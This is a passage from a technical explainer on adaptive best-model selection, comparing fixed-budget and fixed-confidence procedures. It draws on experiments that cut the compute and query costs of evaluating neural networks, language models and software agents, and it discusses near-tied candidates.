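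| 3 | 1/4 | 2,000 | 655 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2,000 | 377 |

The first stage may run out of evaluations, but the second fails to finish with probability at most 1/16. The probability that either stage returns a wrong answer is at most 1/256 + 1/16. Adding these bounds gives a total error probability of at most about 13%. Trying the loosest limit first would usually end the run with an answer that could be wrong half the time.

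The cut-off is essential because some fixed-confidence procedures occasionally run for an extremely long time, or never stop, and one such run would use up the whole budget. Balagopalan and colleagues describe an earlier attempt by Jun and Nowak that instead let each run finish before restarting with a smaller δ.

### The theorem and its price

The theorem for FC2FB requires a procedure that is δ-correct and meets the stopping limit above for every δ between 0 and 1, with the same g and w throughout. It also requires δ₀ ≤ 1/2, Q ≤ T/2 and a budget of at least x × ln(x/Q), where x = 2(g × ln(1/δ₀) + w + 1). Under these conditions,

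> P(error) ≤ 3 × exp(−T / (4Q/ln(1/δ₀) + 4g × log₂(T/Q)))

The logarithm in the denominator comes from the number of stages, because each stage gets a fraction of the budget. For small δ, the required number of evaluations grows roughly like g × ln(1/δ) × ln(g × ln(1/δ)/Q), compared with g × ln(1/δ) when the constants are known.

This overhead can be large at modest budgets. In the example, the theorem's bound is 1.27 at T = 8,000, which guarantees nothing, and it falls to 5% only at about 56,500 evaluations. Analyzing the stages directly shows that about 9,300 evaluations give the first stage enough budget to finish with probability 255/256 and keep the total error below 1%. That is still nearly six times the 1,580 evaluations needed for a 5% error when g and w are known.

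The choice of Q also matters, and the paper's advice varies between 1, N and 2N ln N. With Q = 1, the same budget of 8,000 evaluations would be split into 12 stages of 666, and the first stage with enough budget would be the one with δ = 1/4.

Balagopalan and colleagues also cover procedures whose guarantee holds only at a single error level below about 9%. They run many copies in parallel until about half have stopped, then take a vote. By their formula, 31 copies of a procedure with a 5% error limit are enough to reach a 1% limit. Their analysis does not cover procedures whose stopping times have only been studied as δ approaches zero. It also excludes the ordinary 0.95 posterior rule, which is not δ-correct.

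The conversion is most useful where fixed-confidence methods have better guarantees than existing fixed-budget ones, such as when some models have much noisier scores than others. In a simulation with 32 candidates and unequal noise, FC2FB made fewer errors than sequential halving at every budget tested except the smallest, 1,000 evaluations. Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that FC2FB is less practical for small problems because it discards scores between stages.

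### Procedures that can stop at any time

An anytime procedure does not need a budget or a confidence level in advance. It always has a current choice, and its error bound holds whenever the experimenter ends the run. *An ε-Best-Arm Identification Algorithm for Fixed-Confidence and Beyond* (2023) gives a top-two allocation rule of this kind, which can therefore be used in either formulation.

Balagopalan and colleagues turn FC2FB into an anytime procedure by running it repeatedly, doubling the budget each time. The current choice is the answer from the last completed run. That run accounts for at least a quarter of all evaluations so far, so the error bound keeps the same form, with constants four times as large.

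An anytime error bound can show that the choice will almost certainly be right from some point on. *An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification* (2023) calculates such a point for its procedure, which looks for any model above a set threshold. But the point depends on the models' unknown means, so the experimenter can't tell when the run has reached it.

### Why the reverse is harder

A fixed-budget procedure can't be run with larger and larger budgets until it reaches a given confidence level, because its output doesn't show when to stop. Getting the same winner twice is weak evidence, since two independent runs will agree half the time if two models are equally good. The experimenter could add one of the δ-correct stopping rules described earlier, but the run would then need all the evidence that rule requires.

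*The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (2019) distinguishes the number of evaluations needed to find a right answer from the number needed to verify it. In its main example, each of n points in a row has an unknown label. If the labels happen to switch only once along the row, a binary search can find the whole pattern after about log₂ n measurements (10 for 1,024 points), but verifying that there are no other switches takes all n.

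If 500 of 1,000 candidate models are close enough to the best, testing a few at random will probably turn up a good one. But certifying that no other candidate is much better requires evaluating all 1,000 at least once. *Revisiting Simple Regret* notes that the sample complexity of fixed-budget algorithms is "unverified", meaning that it counts the evaluations needed to find a good model but not those needed to certify it. Because sequential halving doesn't have to certify its choice, it can use fewer evaluations in the four-model example than any δ-correct procedure.

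### No single best error rate

For fixed confidence, the difficulty of a problem can be stated precisely. Garivier and Kaufmann's Track-and-Stop algorithm, which adjusts its allocation as its estimates improve, reaches their lower bound on every problem as δ approaches zero. *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* (Degenne, 2023) defines a complexity as a bound that a single algorithm attains on every problem. Qin had asked in *Open Problem* (2022) whether fixed-budget selection has one.

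A complexity does not always exist. Degenne ruled it out for two models with right-or-wrong answers, and for normally distributed scores with at least e^(80/3) models (about 380 billion). In 2026, Goldberger extended this result to three or more models, both for normal scores of known variance and for right-or-wrong answers. Kaufmann and colleagues had already shown that a complexity does exist for two models with normal scores and known variances.

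Komiyama, Tsuchiya and Honda (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Algorithms for Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification*, explain why the formulations differ. A procedure could spend its first √T evaluations on a pilot that estimates the means, then choose the ideal allocation. The pilot takes up a negligible share of the budget as T grows, but the chance that it is misleading falls only like exp(−c√T), while the error probability of the whole run should fall like exp(−cT). With c = 0.01 and T = 10,000, these expressions equal about 0.37 and 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A fixed-confidence procedure can recover from a misleading pilot by running longer, and misleading pilots are rare enough that this adds little to the average number of evaluations.

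Improving a fixed-budget procedure on one problem can make it worse on another, so Komiyama and colleagues look for the best worst-case error rate relative to a chosen measure of difficulty. They found an algorithm that achieves this rate, but it takes so much computation that it is almost impossible to run. A more practical version, which uses a neural network to choose the allocation, came close to a theoretical limit in their tests but has not been proved optimal. Balagopalan and colleagues' result also leaves the exact rate open, because their comparison ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

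### Ten models

These limits matter much less for ten models than the formulas might suggest. The proven constant in Carpentier and Locatelli's bound is 400, and with fewer than 29 models their bound is weaker than the one they prove without the extra logarithm. Their theorem also applies only to large budgets, which for ten models with H known to be at most 2,625 means above about 120,000 evaluations.

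For ten models, Goldberger's formula implies that on some problems any algorithm needs at least 80% more evaluations than an oracle to reach the same very small error. But the proof uses artificial problems, including one in which the largest gap is more than a billion times the smallest, so it doesn't show that a realistic shortlist would require that many extra evaluations.

Suppose we add six models with an accuracy of 0.70 to the running example, and D's accuracy is also 0.70. Under the normal approximation, sequential halving with all scores kept reaches a 5% error at about 7,900 evaluations, and successive rejects reaches it at about 10,900. A δ-correct procedure needs at least about 9,500 on average. Raising B's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.79 would multiply all three figures by nearly four.

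## How much compute did each save in experiments?

In experiments with real models, adaptive methods have saved between about a third and more than nine-tenths of the evaluations. The range is wide partly because some researchers measure savings against running every model on every item, and others against a method that already stops early or avoids weak models.

### FIESTA's sentiment models

Moss and colleagues tested fixed-confidence and fixed-budget selection in 2019 on target-dependent sentiment analysis, the task of judging what a text expresses about one particular thing, such as the service in a restaurant review. They compared two versions of each of four neural network designs. The weaker version had shorter word vectors (the lists of numbers that represent words) and no dropout, a technique that reduces overfitting. For each evaluation, they trained a model on a new random split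 of the data with a new seed and measured its F1 score, which penalises both missed labels and wrong ones. After 500 evaluations of each model, a design called TDLSTM had the highest average score, slightly ahead of two others. A selection run counted as correct if it returned this model.

The fixed-budget test added four versions with word vectors of intermediate length, for a total of 12 candidates, and ran sequential halving 10,000 times. With 204 evaluations, sequential halving returned the best model in 99% of runs, compared with 85% for equal allocation. It was also more reliable across a wide range of other budgets.

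Equal allocation gives each of the 12 models 17 evaluations, or 204 overall. Sequential halving, by the formula in Moss and colleagues' algorithm, uses the same budget to evaluate each model four times, drop six, and eventually give each of the two finalists 54 evaluations in total. Equal allocation would need 648 evaluations to give the two leading models 54 each, so sequential halving probably saved about two-thirds of the compute at this level of reliability.

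The fixed-confidence test used the original eight models and compared top-two Thompson sampling with a procedure that evaluated all eight in every round. Each procedure ran 500 times.

| δ | All eight models each round: mean evaluations (range) | Correct | Top-two Thompson sampling: mean evaluations (range) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 281 (48–1,552) | 100% | 130 (27–518) | 100% |
| 0.1 | 206 (40–1,192) | 99% | 96 (24–460) | 99% |
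| 0.2 | 128 (32–608) | 96% | 65 (24–274) | 97% |

Top-two sampling roughly halved the average number of evaluations at every confidence level. Both procedures stopped when the same posterior probability passed the same threshold, so the whole saving came from how they chose the next model to evaluate.

The runs varied a lot in length. At δ = 0.05, the shortest run with top-two sampling took 27 evaluations, including the compulsory first 24 (three for each model), and the longest took four times the average. Compute reserved for 130 evaluations would often have run out before the procedure stopped.

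The procedures were also right more often than the threshold required. At δ = 0.2, top-two sampling chose the wrong model in about 3% of runs, although the stopping rule allows a 20% posterior probability of error. This fits the earlier finding that posterior stopping makes fewer errors than its stated level when the best models are not nearly tied. On this task, an experimenter who needed only 97% reliability could have set δ to 0.2 and used half the evaluations that δ = 0.05 requires, but could not have known this beforehand.

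The two tests do not show which formulation needs less compute. The fixed-budget test had four extra candidates, some of which may have performed almost as well as the best model. Its 204 evaluations were also set in advance, whereas the fixed-confidence test's 130 is an average over runs of very different lengths.

### Running evaluations in parallel

Top-two Thompson sampling needs each result before it can choose the next evaluation, so extra machines sit idle. Sequential halving suits parallel computing better because the evaluations within a round do not depend on one another. In the 12-model test, its four rounds contain 48, 48, 51 and 50 evaluations. With 51 machines, the selection would take about as long as four training runs.

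For fixed confidence, Moss and colleagues tried batch Thompson sampling, which draws four or eight models at once, each with probability equal to its current posterior probability of being best. The same model can appear several times in a batch, with a different seed and split each time. If some models train faster, each machine can also draw its next model as soon as it is free.

The next table gives the mean number of evaluations and, in brackets, the number of sequential steps needed when each batch runs in parallel.

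| δ | All eight models each round | Top-two, one at a time | Batches of four | Batches of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 281 (35) | 130 (130) | 282 (71) | 315 (39) |
| 0.1 | 206 (26) | 96 (96) | 144 (36) | 178 (22) |
| 0.2 | 128 (16) | 65 (65) | 76 (19) | 106 (13) |

At δ = 0.05, batch sampling eliminated the entire compute saving. With eight machines, evaluating all eight models in each step took less compute than batch sampling and finished slightly sooner. At the two lower confidence levels, batches of eight used less compute and finished sooner.

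Moss and colleagues attribute the loss to Thompson sampling's preference for the current leader. Once the leader has a posterior probability of 0.9, a batch of eight contains 7.2 evaluations of it on average, and 43% of batches contain nothing else.

However, the experiment both introduced batches and replaced top-two sampling with ordinary Thompson sampling. Russo had already found that ordinary Thompson sampling was much slower than the top-two version at reaching 0.95, even when running one evaluation at a time. Doubling the batch size from four to eight added only 12% here, so much of the loss may come from giving up the top-two step rather than from parallel computing. In 2019, Moss and colleagues described a batch version of top-two sampling as an open problem.

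### Predicting the missing scores

Language model benchmarks can be expensive enough to make these savings worthwhile. Tolochinsky and colleagues cite costs of up to $2,829 for one evaluation on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and about $40,000 for comparing nine models on nine benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues estimate that running 153 models on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers, costs almost $800. Testing 205 prompts for one small model on 784 school math questions from GSM8K took 78 hours on a graphics processor.

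Researchers usually test selection procedures for language models by replay. They start with a complete table of recorded scores, with a row for each model and a column for each item. The procedure receives a score only when it selects that cell for evaluation. Replays take almost no compute to repeat, and the full table shows which model has the highest average.

Zhou and colleagues replayed six such tables 50 times each. On AlpacaEval without GPT-4 Turbo, UCB-E found the best model in every run after evaluating 8% of the cells (about 9,900). Methods that chose cells at random needed 80% to 90%. Across the six tables, the share needed ranged from just under 5% on the easiest to more than 20% on the hardest, and difficulty, H, predicted the order. Tables comparing prompts for a single model were usually harder than tables comparing different models, possibly because the prompts performed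 similarly.

Their second algorithm also predicts the scores that it has not yet seen. A question that most models answer correctly is probably easy for the next model too, and a model that has done well so far will probably do well on similar questions. Low-rank factorisation captures such patterns by giving each model and each item a short list of numbers and combining the two lists to predict the score. In the simplest case, rank one, each list has a single number:

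> predicted score = (number for the model) × (number for the item)

If the table of 205 prompts and 784 questions followed this rule exactly, 205 + 784 − 1 = 988 scores would be enough to fill in all 160,720 cells. Real tables follow it only approximately, so the predictions contain errors.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Evaluate 5% of the cells at random.
2. Fit 64 factorisations, leaving out a different random part of the observed scores each time.
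3. Estimate each model's accuracy from its observed scores and the average predictions for the rest.
4. Treat disagreement among the 64 predictions as a measure of uncertainty, and add a bonus for uncertainty to each model's estimated accuracy.
5. Pick the model with the highest total and evaluate it on the items whose predictions are most uncertain. Then return to step 2.

On the harder tables, this version needed about ten percentage points less of the table than UCB-E to reach high precision. On easy tables such as AlpacaEval, plain UCB-E was better by two or three points, partly because it does not need a random first stage. Choosing uncertain items also mattered. On the hardest table, a variant that used the predicted averages but picked items at random did much worse than the full algorithm.

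Batching also worsened results when Zhou and colleagues tried batches of 1, 32 and 128 items. Single items gave the best results, especially on hard tables, and batches of 128 were significantly worse. The team still used batches of 32 in its main tests because smaller batches require more frequent refitting. With batches of two, reaching full precision took almost 16 times as long as with 32.

### Removing the bias from predictions

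If the factorisation predicts too low a score for a model that is strong in an unusual way, an optimistic rule such as UCB-E may stop evaluating that model, and the error then persists. Tolochinsky and colleagues address this with PULSE, a fixed-budget procedure that also chooses models by UCB-E's rule but corrects the predicted scores with real ones.

Suppose a benchmark has n items and a model has yet to answer u of them. PULSE picks one of the u items at random, runs the model on it and computes

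> estimate = (1/n) × [sum of earlier scores + λ × (sum of predictions for the u items) + u × (new score − λ × prediction for the new item)]

The last term, averaged over the possible choices of the new item, equals the total difference between the real scores and the weighted predictions on all u items. Adding this correction cancels the predictions and leaves the real total, so the estimate is right on average however bad the predictions are. PULSE averages these estimates over all the steps at which it selected the model. It sets the weight λ, which lies between 0 and 1, from past data before it gets the new score.

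Suppose a model has answered 20 of 100 items and got 16 right. It would get 60 of the remaining 80 right, so its true accuracy is 76%. The predictions are 0.95 for each of those 60 items and 0.30 for each of the other 20, which add up to 63. Treating them as real scores would give (16 + 63)/100, or 79%, which is too high.

With λ = 1, PULSE's estimate depends on the item it draws:

| New answer | Chance | Estimate with predictions | Estimate without predictions (λ = 0) |
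|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 75% | 83% | 96% |
| Wrong | 25% | 55% | 16% |
| Average | – | 76% | 76% |

Both versions are right on average, but predictions reduce the standard deviation of the estimates from 35 points to about 12, so PULSE needs fewer items for the same precision. Predictions help only if they distinguish items the model will get right from those it will get wrong. A prediction of 0.85 for every item would leave the two estimates at 96% and 16%.

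The ideal λ multiplies the variance of each new estimate by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual scores on the unanswered items. A correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the variance, and 0.7 removes about half. PULSE can only approximate the ideal λ, because the exact value depends on unobserved scores.

Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on recorded scores for about 4,400 models and 21,500 questions across two benchmarks. They used the older half of the models to learn the numbers for each question, then selected the best model from the newer half. They also built smaller pools of 1,000 models in which the best model led by about one, two or three percentage points. They ran each procedure 500 times, with up to 540,800 model calls per run. On MMLU-Pro, the larger benchmark, that limit is about 2% of the calls needed to run every newer model on every question.

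PULSE reached a 95% success rate with up to 46% fewer calls than UCB-E. The calculations for a full run took about a minute. A version that treated predictions as real scores did worst in every test, worse even than UCB-E without predictions.

Zhou and colleagues had found uncorrected predictions useful on hard tables, which does not necessarily conflict with the PULSE tests. Their algorithm evaluates the items with the most uncertain predictions, whereas the uncorrected version there chooses items at random. They also recommend a rank-one factorisation, because they start with no data on the questions and higher ranks overfit when scores are scarce. Tolochinsky and colleagues could use rank 100 because they already had complete scores for thousands of older models. An evaluator with a new private benchmark would not have those scores, and so might not achieve the 46% saving.

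### Asking every model the same questions

Paired comparison also uses the similarity between models, and it needs no predictions. A question's difficulty affects both models' scores, so subtracting one score from the other largely cancels its effect.

When answers are marked right or wrong, questions that both models get right or both get wrong contribute nothing to the difference in their scores. If only A is right on 6% of questions and only B is right on 4%, A leads by two points, as in the running example. The difference has a variance of about 0.10 per question, compared with 0.33 if the models answer separate questions. A needs about 670 shared questions to outscore B with 95% probability, compared with 2,240 per model if the questions are separate.

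Lyu, Nejma and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to a fixed budget in *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs*. Like successive rejects, SySRs (synchronized successive rejects) drops one model at a time, but it tests all the remaining models on the same questions. It has no parameters to tune, and its error bound improves as the models' answers become more similar. Across 15 standard benchmarks, it had a lower average error rate than every method they compared it with. It also had the smallest worst-case budget for reliably finding the best model, and they report that it can cut the cost of selection by a factor of three. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) later used UCB-E, its low-rank version and SySRs as comparison methods, and also takes the price of each evaluation into account.

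For fixed confidence, the comparison on shared questions must also stay valid when it is checked repeatedly. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times. Rank intervals designed for a single check, with a nominal error rate of 5%, were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs.

Khosravi and Huo's method, RankCS, keeps a running e-process for each ordered pair of models, based on the difference between their scores on each question. It rules out a possible ordering of the whole set when the average evidence against the comparisons that ordering implies reaches 1/δ, or 20 at δ = 0.05. The evaluator can retire a model, meaning permanently stop asking it questions, once its status is settled, for example once it is certainly inside or outside the top five.

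Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, aim to reduce the number of queries further with PACE, a method that finds the K best models without ranking them. With K = 1 this is ordinary best-model selection, but their benchmark experiments look for the top five of 15 models. The difficulty of that problem depends on the gap between the fifth and sixth models, not the gap between the first and second.

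There are 3,003 ways to choose five models from 15, and PACE keeps a separate e-process for each set. It adds to the evidence against a set when models outside it outscore models inside it. In Kuang and Xia's example, models A, B and C have average scores so far of 0.80, 0.51 and 0.49. To test whether A and C are the top two, PACE bets that B will outscore C on the next question, because B's lead over C contradicts that set. RankCS, by contrast, averages strong evidence from a few pairs with weaker evidence from the others, which can delay a decision.

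PACE discards a set when the evidence against it reaches 20 and stops when one set remains. It gives a wrong answer only if it discards the true set, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of that to 5%. PACE therefore does not have to divide the tolerated error among the 3,003 sets.

The selective form of PACE sends each new question only to models whose place in the top five is still in doubt. It occasionally queries all the models, with a probability that shrinks as the run goes on, so a skipped model can come back into consideration.

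Kuang and Xia simulated 12 models, keeping each model's accuracy fixed, with a five-point gap at the boundary of the top three, and varying how strongly question difficulty affected all the models together. When every model answered every question, PACE needed an average of 2,138 questions with no shared difficulty and 480 with very strong shared difficulty. The number of questions needed by bandit methods that do not use score differences hardly changed. Pairing can also increase the number of questions needed. PACE needed 3,394 when questions that were easy for the top three were hard for the others, though RankCS still needed more.

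### What PACE and RankCS cost on six benchmarks

Kuang and Xia took 15 models spaced evenly through the ranking of 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public comparison of open models. They replayed each benchmark 100 times with δ = 0.05. In the table, a query is one model answering one question. The last column gives the number of queries needed to ask all 15 models every question once.

| Benchmark | Gap between ranks 5 and 6 | RankCS with retirement | Selective PACE | Saving | Full benchmark |
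|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.97 points | 83,441 | 52,630 | 36.9% | 210,630 |
| HellaSwag | 0.73 points | 56,569 | 35,201 | 37.8% | 150,630 |
| GSM8K | 10.39 points | 2,451 | 1,576 | 35.7% | 19,785 |
| TruthfulQA | 1.63 points | 22,894 | 14,214 | 37.9% | 12,255 |
| WinoGrande | 1.34 points | 56,821 | 36,652 | 35.5% | 19,005 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.28 points | 44,384 | 27,351 | 38.4% | 17,580 |

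PACE consistently used fewer queries than RankCS, saving 35.5% to 38.4%. RankCS used a simpler rule for deciding how much to bet on each question, but this explains little of the difference. When Kuang and Xia gave RankCS the same betting rule as PACE, PACE still used 33.2% to 43.3% fewer queries.

Skipping settled models saved far more queries than using PACE's sharper test. On MMLU, with all 15 models answering every question, RankCS needed 489,026 queries and PACE needed 286,979. Retiring settled models alone cut RankCS's total to 83,441, and selective querying cut PACE's to 52,630.

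On TruthfulQA, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, even selective PACE used more queries than running the full benchmark, which asks every model every question once. This can happen because the replay draws questions with replacement, so the same question can come up many times. The recorded questions stand in for an unlimited supply of similar ones, and PACE needs enough evidence to support a claim about that whole supply.

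For an evaluator who cares only about the questions in the benchmark, and whose models give the same answers every time, running all of TruthfulQA would be better because it would identify the top five exactly and use less compute. Supporting a claim about new questions of the same kind would take more questions than TruthfulQA contains. RankCS also has a version for a fixed benchmark, which takes questions in random order without repeats and adjusts for the number remaining.

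Two racing methods, BRR and VRR, did much worse. They give all the remaining models the same question but do not cancel out its difficulty. With a limit of 100,000 questions per run, they finished all 100 runs only on GSM8K, the only one of the six benchmarks with a wide gap between the fifth and sixth models. On TruthfulQA, BRR finished 71 runs and VRR none. Even on GSM8K, BRR used 19,019 queries and VRR 14,342, so PACE used 91.7% fewer queries than BRR and 89.0% fewer than VRR.

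When evaluators only need to know whether one particular model belongs in the top five, PACE can test that without determining which other models do. Across the six benchmarks, this took 45.6% to 68.4% fewer queries than RankCS with retirement, depending on the benchmark and the model's rank.

### The limits of replay

A figure such as "95% identification" has a different meaning in the PULSE and PACE experiments. Tolochinsky and colleagues knew which model was best, so they could run PULSE 500 times, count how often it returned that model at each budget, and find the budget at which the success rate reached 95%. An evaluator with new models cannot measure this success rate and does not know the UCB-E budget to which the 46% saving applies. Like other fixed-budget procedures, PULSE returns a model without indicating whether that run is among the 95% that succeed.

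PACE's 5% limit on errors holds even when nobody knows the right answer. The replay is only a check on that limit, and in it PACE returned the correct top five in all 100 runs on every benchmark in the table. PACE uses some of its compute to guarantee the limit, and PULSE and SySRs provide no such guarantee. The savings of the two kinds of method are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same models.

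Replays also leave out prediction noise, because each cell of the table holds one recorded answer. The model with the best recorded average might therefore not be the best over repeated runs. Moss and colleagues included variation from both splits and seeds in their scores, but they too must have reused results, presumably by drawing from the 500 recorded evaluations of each model. Otherwise, their 10,000 fixed-budget runs of 204 evaluations each would have required about two million training runs.

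Researchers define a correct choice differently. Tolochinsky and colleagues require the single best model. Zhou and colleagues accept any model close to the best, because a small difference on a limited set of questions might reverse on a larger one. One of their criteria accepts models within one percentage point of the best, and another accepts models that a significance test cannot distinguish from it. Their strictest criterion allows a difference of 0.1 points, which is less than one answer on the 784 GSM8K questions, so only exact ties qualify.

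The number of runs limits how precisely an experiment can measure a procedure's error rate. If a procedure is right in all 50 runs, its true error rate could still be almost 6%. If it is right in all 100 runs, the rate could be as high as 3%, and with 500 out of 500, as high as 0.6%. Fifty runs are enough to show a large saving in compute but not to confirm an error rate of 1%.

Tuning can also make a method look better in a replay than it would on a first run with new data. Zhou and colleagues set UCB-E's exploration parameter to 1 because that value worked best on all six of their tables. Tolochinsky and colleagues used the same value for their methods. It is encouraging that the value worked on several benchmarks, but an evaluator with one new benchmark cannot check it there without collecting the scores that the procedure is meant to make unnecessary.

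The savings also depend on which models are compared. Kuang and Xia's main pools contain models from the whole range of the leaderboard, many of which are easy to rule out. Zhou and colleagues' AlpacaEval table includes every model listed in May 2024. A company choosing between a few strong models has already removed most of the weak ones, so an adaptive method can save it much less compute.

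## What happens when the leading models are nearly tied?

As the gap between the two best models shrinks, a fixed-budget run still ends on time, but its choice between them becomes close to random. A δ-correct fixed-confidence run keeps its error probability within the limit but needs more and more evaluations. The table shows both effects in the four-model example as B's accuracy rises from 0.78 to 0.80, the same as A's. The fixed-budget column is for sequential halving with 8,000 evaluations and all scores kept. The last column shows when the one-sided e-process described earlier would stop if the observed accuracies equalled the true ones.

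| B's true accuracy | Fixed budget: chance of choosing B | Minimum for any δ-correct procedure at δ = 0.05, average items each for A and B | One-sided e-process, items each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 2.9% | 4,400 | 9,300 |
| 0.79 | 17% | 17,300 | 41,000 |
| 0.799 | 46% | 1.7 million | 5.6 million |
| 0.80 | 50% | no finite number | never stops |

When B's accuracy is 0.799, the fixed-budget run chooses the wrong model almost half the time, but each mistake lowers accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. A δ-correct procedure uses millions of evaluations to avoid that small loss. A larger budget hardly helps, since sequential halving would need about 2.3 million evaluations to bring its error back to 5%.

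If the leading models are exactly tied, a δ-correct procedure may never stop. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) requires a δ-correct procedure to stop eventually, but only when one model is strictly best.

Suppose models A and B both have an accuracy of 0.80. If B were very slightly more accurate, it would be the only right answer, and the probability of stopping with any other answer could be at most δ. Such a small change would barely affect the scores from any given number of evaluations, so the same limit must hold at the tie. By the same argument, the probability of stopping with an answer other than A is also at most δ. Every run that stops returns an answer other than A or an answer other than B, so the probability of stopping is at most 2δ. With δ = 0.05, at least 90% of runs never stop.

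Hong and colleagues describe the same conflict in terms of hypothesis tests. For a given number of samples, the probability of declaring A best changes smoothly with A's mean, so it cannot jump from at most 5% just below the tie to at least 95% just above it.

### Software agents that benchmarks cannot separate

Real candidates are often too close in performance for the available tasks to distinguish them. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) extracted 58,197 run-task records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of results for AI agents. An agent here is a language model plus its scaffold, the software that lets it edit files, run tests and use other tools. Their main benchmark was a small version of SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software, and they repeated the analysis on six other benchmarks.

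On each benchmark, some agent runs were more accurate than every cheaper run. For 27 of the 35 steps up in price between these runs, a paired test on the shared tasks, corrected for the number of comparisons, could not rule out equal accuracy. On SWE-bench, the test could not distinguish the most accurate run, which cost $170.78, from a $34.16 run that scored 14.6 percentage points lower.

Such a large lead can remain unresolved because the runs had only 48 tasks in common, so 14.6 points is seven tasks. The test uses only the tasks on which two agents disagree. If all m disagreements favour the same agent, its p-value is

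> 2 × (1/2)^m

If all m disagreements favor the same agent, the p-value first falls below 0.05 at m = 6. On 48 tasks, a lead of fewer than six tasks, or 12.5 percentage points, therefore can't pass the test, even before the correction for multiple comparisons. Disagreements usually go both ways, which makes the test harder to pass. An agent that wins ten disputed tasks and loses three leads by seven, but the p-value is 0.09.

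Every pair of runs was unresolved on two benchmarks, AssistantBench (33 tasks) and SciCode (65 tasks). On AssistantBench, the smallest detectable lead was 18.2 points, but the best and worst runs were only 15.2 points apart, so no pair could have been resolved. Unresolved pairs are not necessarily close, however. On SWE-bench, only 4.8% of pairs had a 90% interval for the difference that lay entirely within ten points of zero.

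Srinivasan and Menzies also replayed several selection methods under spending limits. A choice counted as a success if the agent was affordable and its accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of the best affordable agent. Sequential halving, which they call successive halving, reached an average success rate of 80% on SWE-bench after spending about $354, or 6.6% of the $5,400 needed to run every agent on every task. Testing all the agents on randomly chosen tasks took $756 to reach the same rate. These figures assume the evaluator knows what each task will cost before running it.

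This target is easier to meet on benchmarks that can separate fewer pairs of agents, because more agents count as a correct choice. On SciCode any affordable agent qualified, so several methods reached the target at the smallest budget tested. Under the stricter criterion of finding the highest-scoring affordable agent, sequential halving succeeded only 60.5% of the time on SWE-bench with a quarter of the full cost, although its choices scored just 1.4 points below that agent on average.

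The team also tried stopping early, once the predicted accuracy gain from one more step was small for every candidate. On SWE-bench, with a budget of 25% of a full evaluation, this reduced budget use by 16.1 percentage points but lowered the success rate from 0.756 to 0.614. On benchmarks that separate few agents, early stopping saved more of the budget and hardly changed the success rate, because almost any choice counted as a success. Unlike the stopping rules described earlier, this one is not designed to reach a given confidence level.

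### Accepting a model that is close enough

The Bayesian rule for good selection accepts any model within a tolerance ε of the best. A fixed-confidence procedure can guarantee that it selects such a model with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the true means are. This tolerance stays the same when the data are poor, unlike the target in the agent study, which widens.

The stopping rule in *An ε-Best-Arm Identification Algorithm for Fixed-Confidence and Beyond* changes the usual likelihood ratio test only by adding ε to the leader's observed lead. For scores with a variance of at most 1, the run ends when every rival satisfies

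> (leader's average − rival's average + ε) / √(1/n_leader + 1/n_rival) ≥ threshold

When the leading models are tied, the observed lead shrinks towards zero as scores accumulate, but ε stays fixed, so the left-hand side of the stopping condition keeps growing. It eventually passes the threshold, which grows much more slowly, and the run ends. For small δ, each model adds to the total number of scores in proportion to the smaller of 1/ε² and 1/gap², so the total is finite even at an exact tie.

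Adding a tolerance of one percentage point to the e-process in the table reduces the items needed for A and B to about 3,900 each when B's accuracy is 0.78. The figures are about 9,100 at 0.79, 32,900 at 0.799 and 40,300 at an exact tie. In the last three cases either model is an acceptable answer, so the procedure doesn't need to determine which is ahead. But the evaluator can claim only that the chosen model is within one percentage point of the best.

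The paper's top-two allocation rule adds a similar slack when it picks the challenger. In the paper's experiments, runs took much longer when this slack was smaller than ε, while a larger slack did little harm.

A tolerance also changes which fixed-budget results count as errors. With 8,000 evaluations and B at 0.799, sequential halving picks the lower of the two top models 46% of the time but almost never returns a model more than one point below the best. With B at 0.78, the error rate stays at 2.9% because B is outside the tolerance.

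Bechhofer's original guarantee is an older and weaker version of the idea, since it applies only when the best model leads by at least a chosen margin. *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure* (2015) defines the indifference zone as the sets of means in which the best model's lead is smaller than that margin, so the guarantee does not apply there.

An experimenter who knows the smallest gap that matters can fix the number of evaluations beforehand. With four models and a one-point margin, a single batch of about 14,000 items per model is needed at the 95% confidence level. This assumes a score variance of about 0.165, which is typical of right-or-wrong answers near 80% accuracy.

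With B at 0.799, the example falls inside the indifference zone, so the guarantee no longer applies and the procedure need not return A or B. For example, a procedure could return a random model whenever the two highest averages finish within half a point of each other. Given enough items, the averages almost never finish that close when A leads by a full point, so the procedure can meet Bechhofer's requirement. But with B at 0.799, it would often return C or D.

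Hong and colleagues cite published counterexamples of this kind by Eckman and Henderson. A guarantee of good selection does imply a guarantee of correct selection when the best model leads by more than ε, because no other model is then within ε of the best.

### Returning a set of models

Another remedy is to return every model that the data have not ruled out. This set is guaranteed to contain the best model with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the true means are. A fixed budget is enough, because a near-tie makes the set larger rather than the run longer.

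Suppose each of the four models answers 2,000 items, and the evaluator keeps every model whose average is within a margin of the highest. Under the normal approximation with equal variances, a margin of about 2.6 points ensures that the best model is kept at least 95% of the time. C and D almost always drop out. If B's true accuracy is 0.799, the evaluator keeps both A and B in about 96% of runs. If it is 0.78, the evaluator keeps both in about 69% of runs and only A in about 31%.

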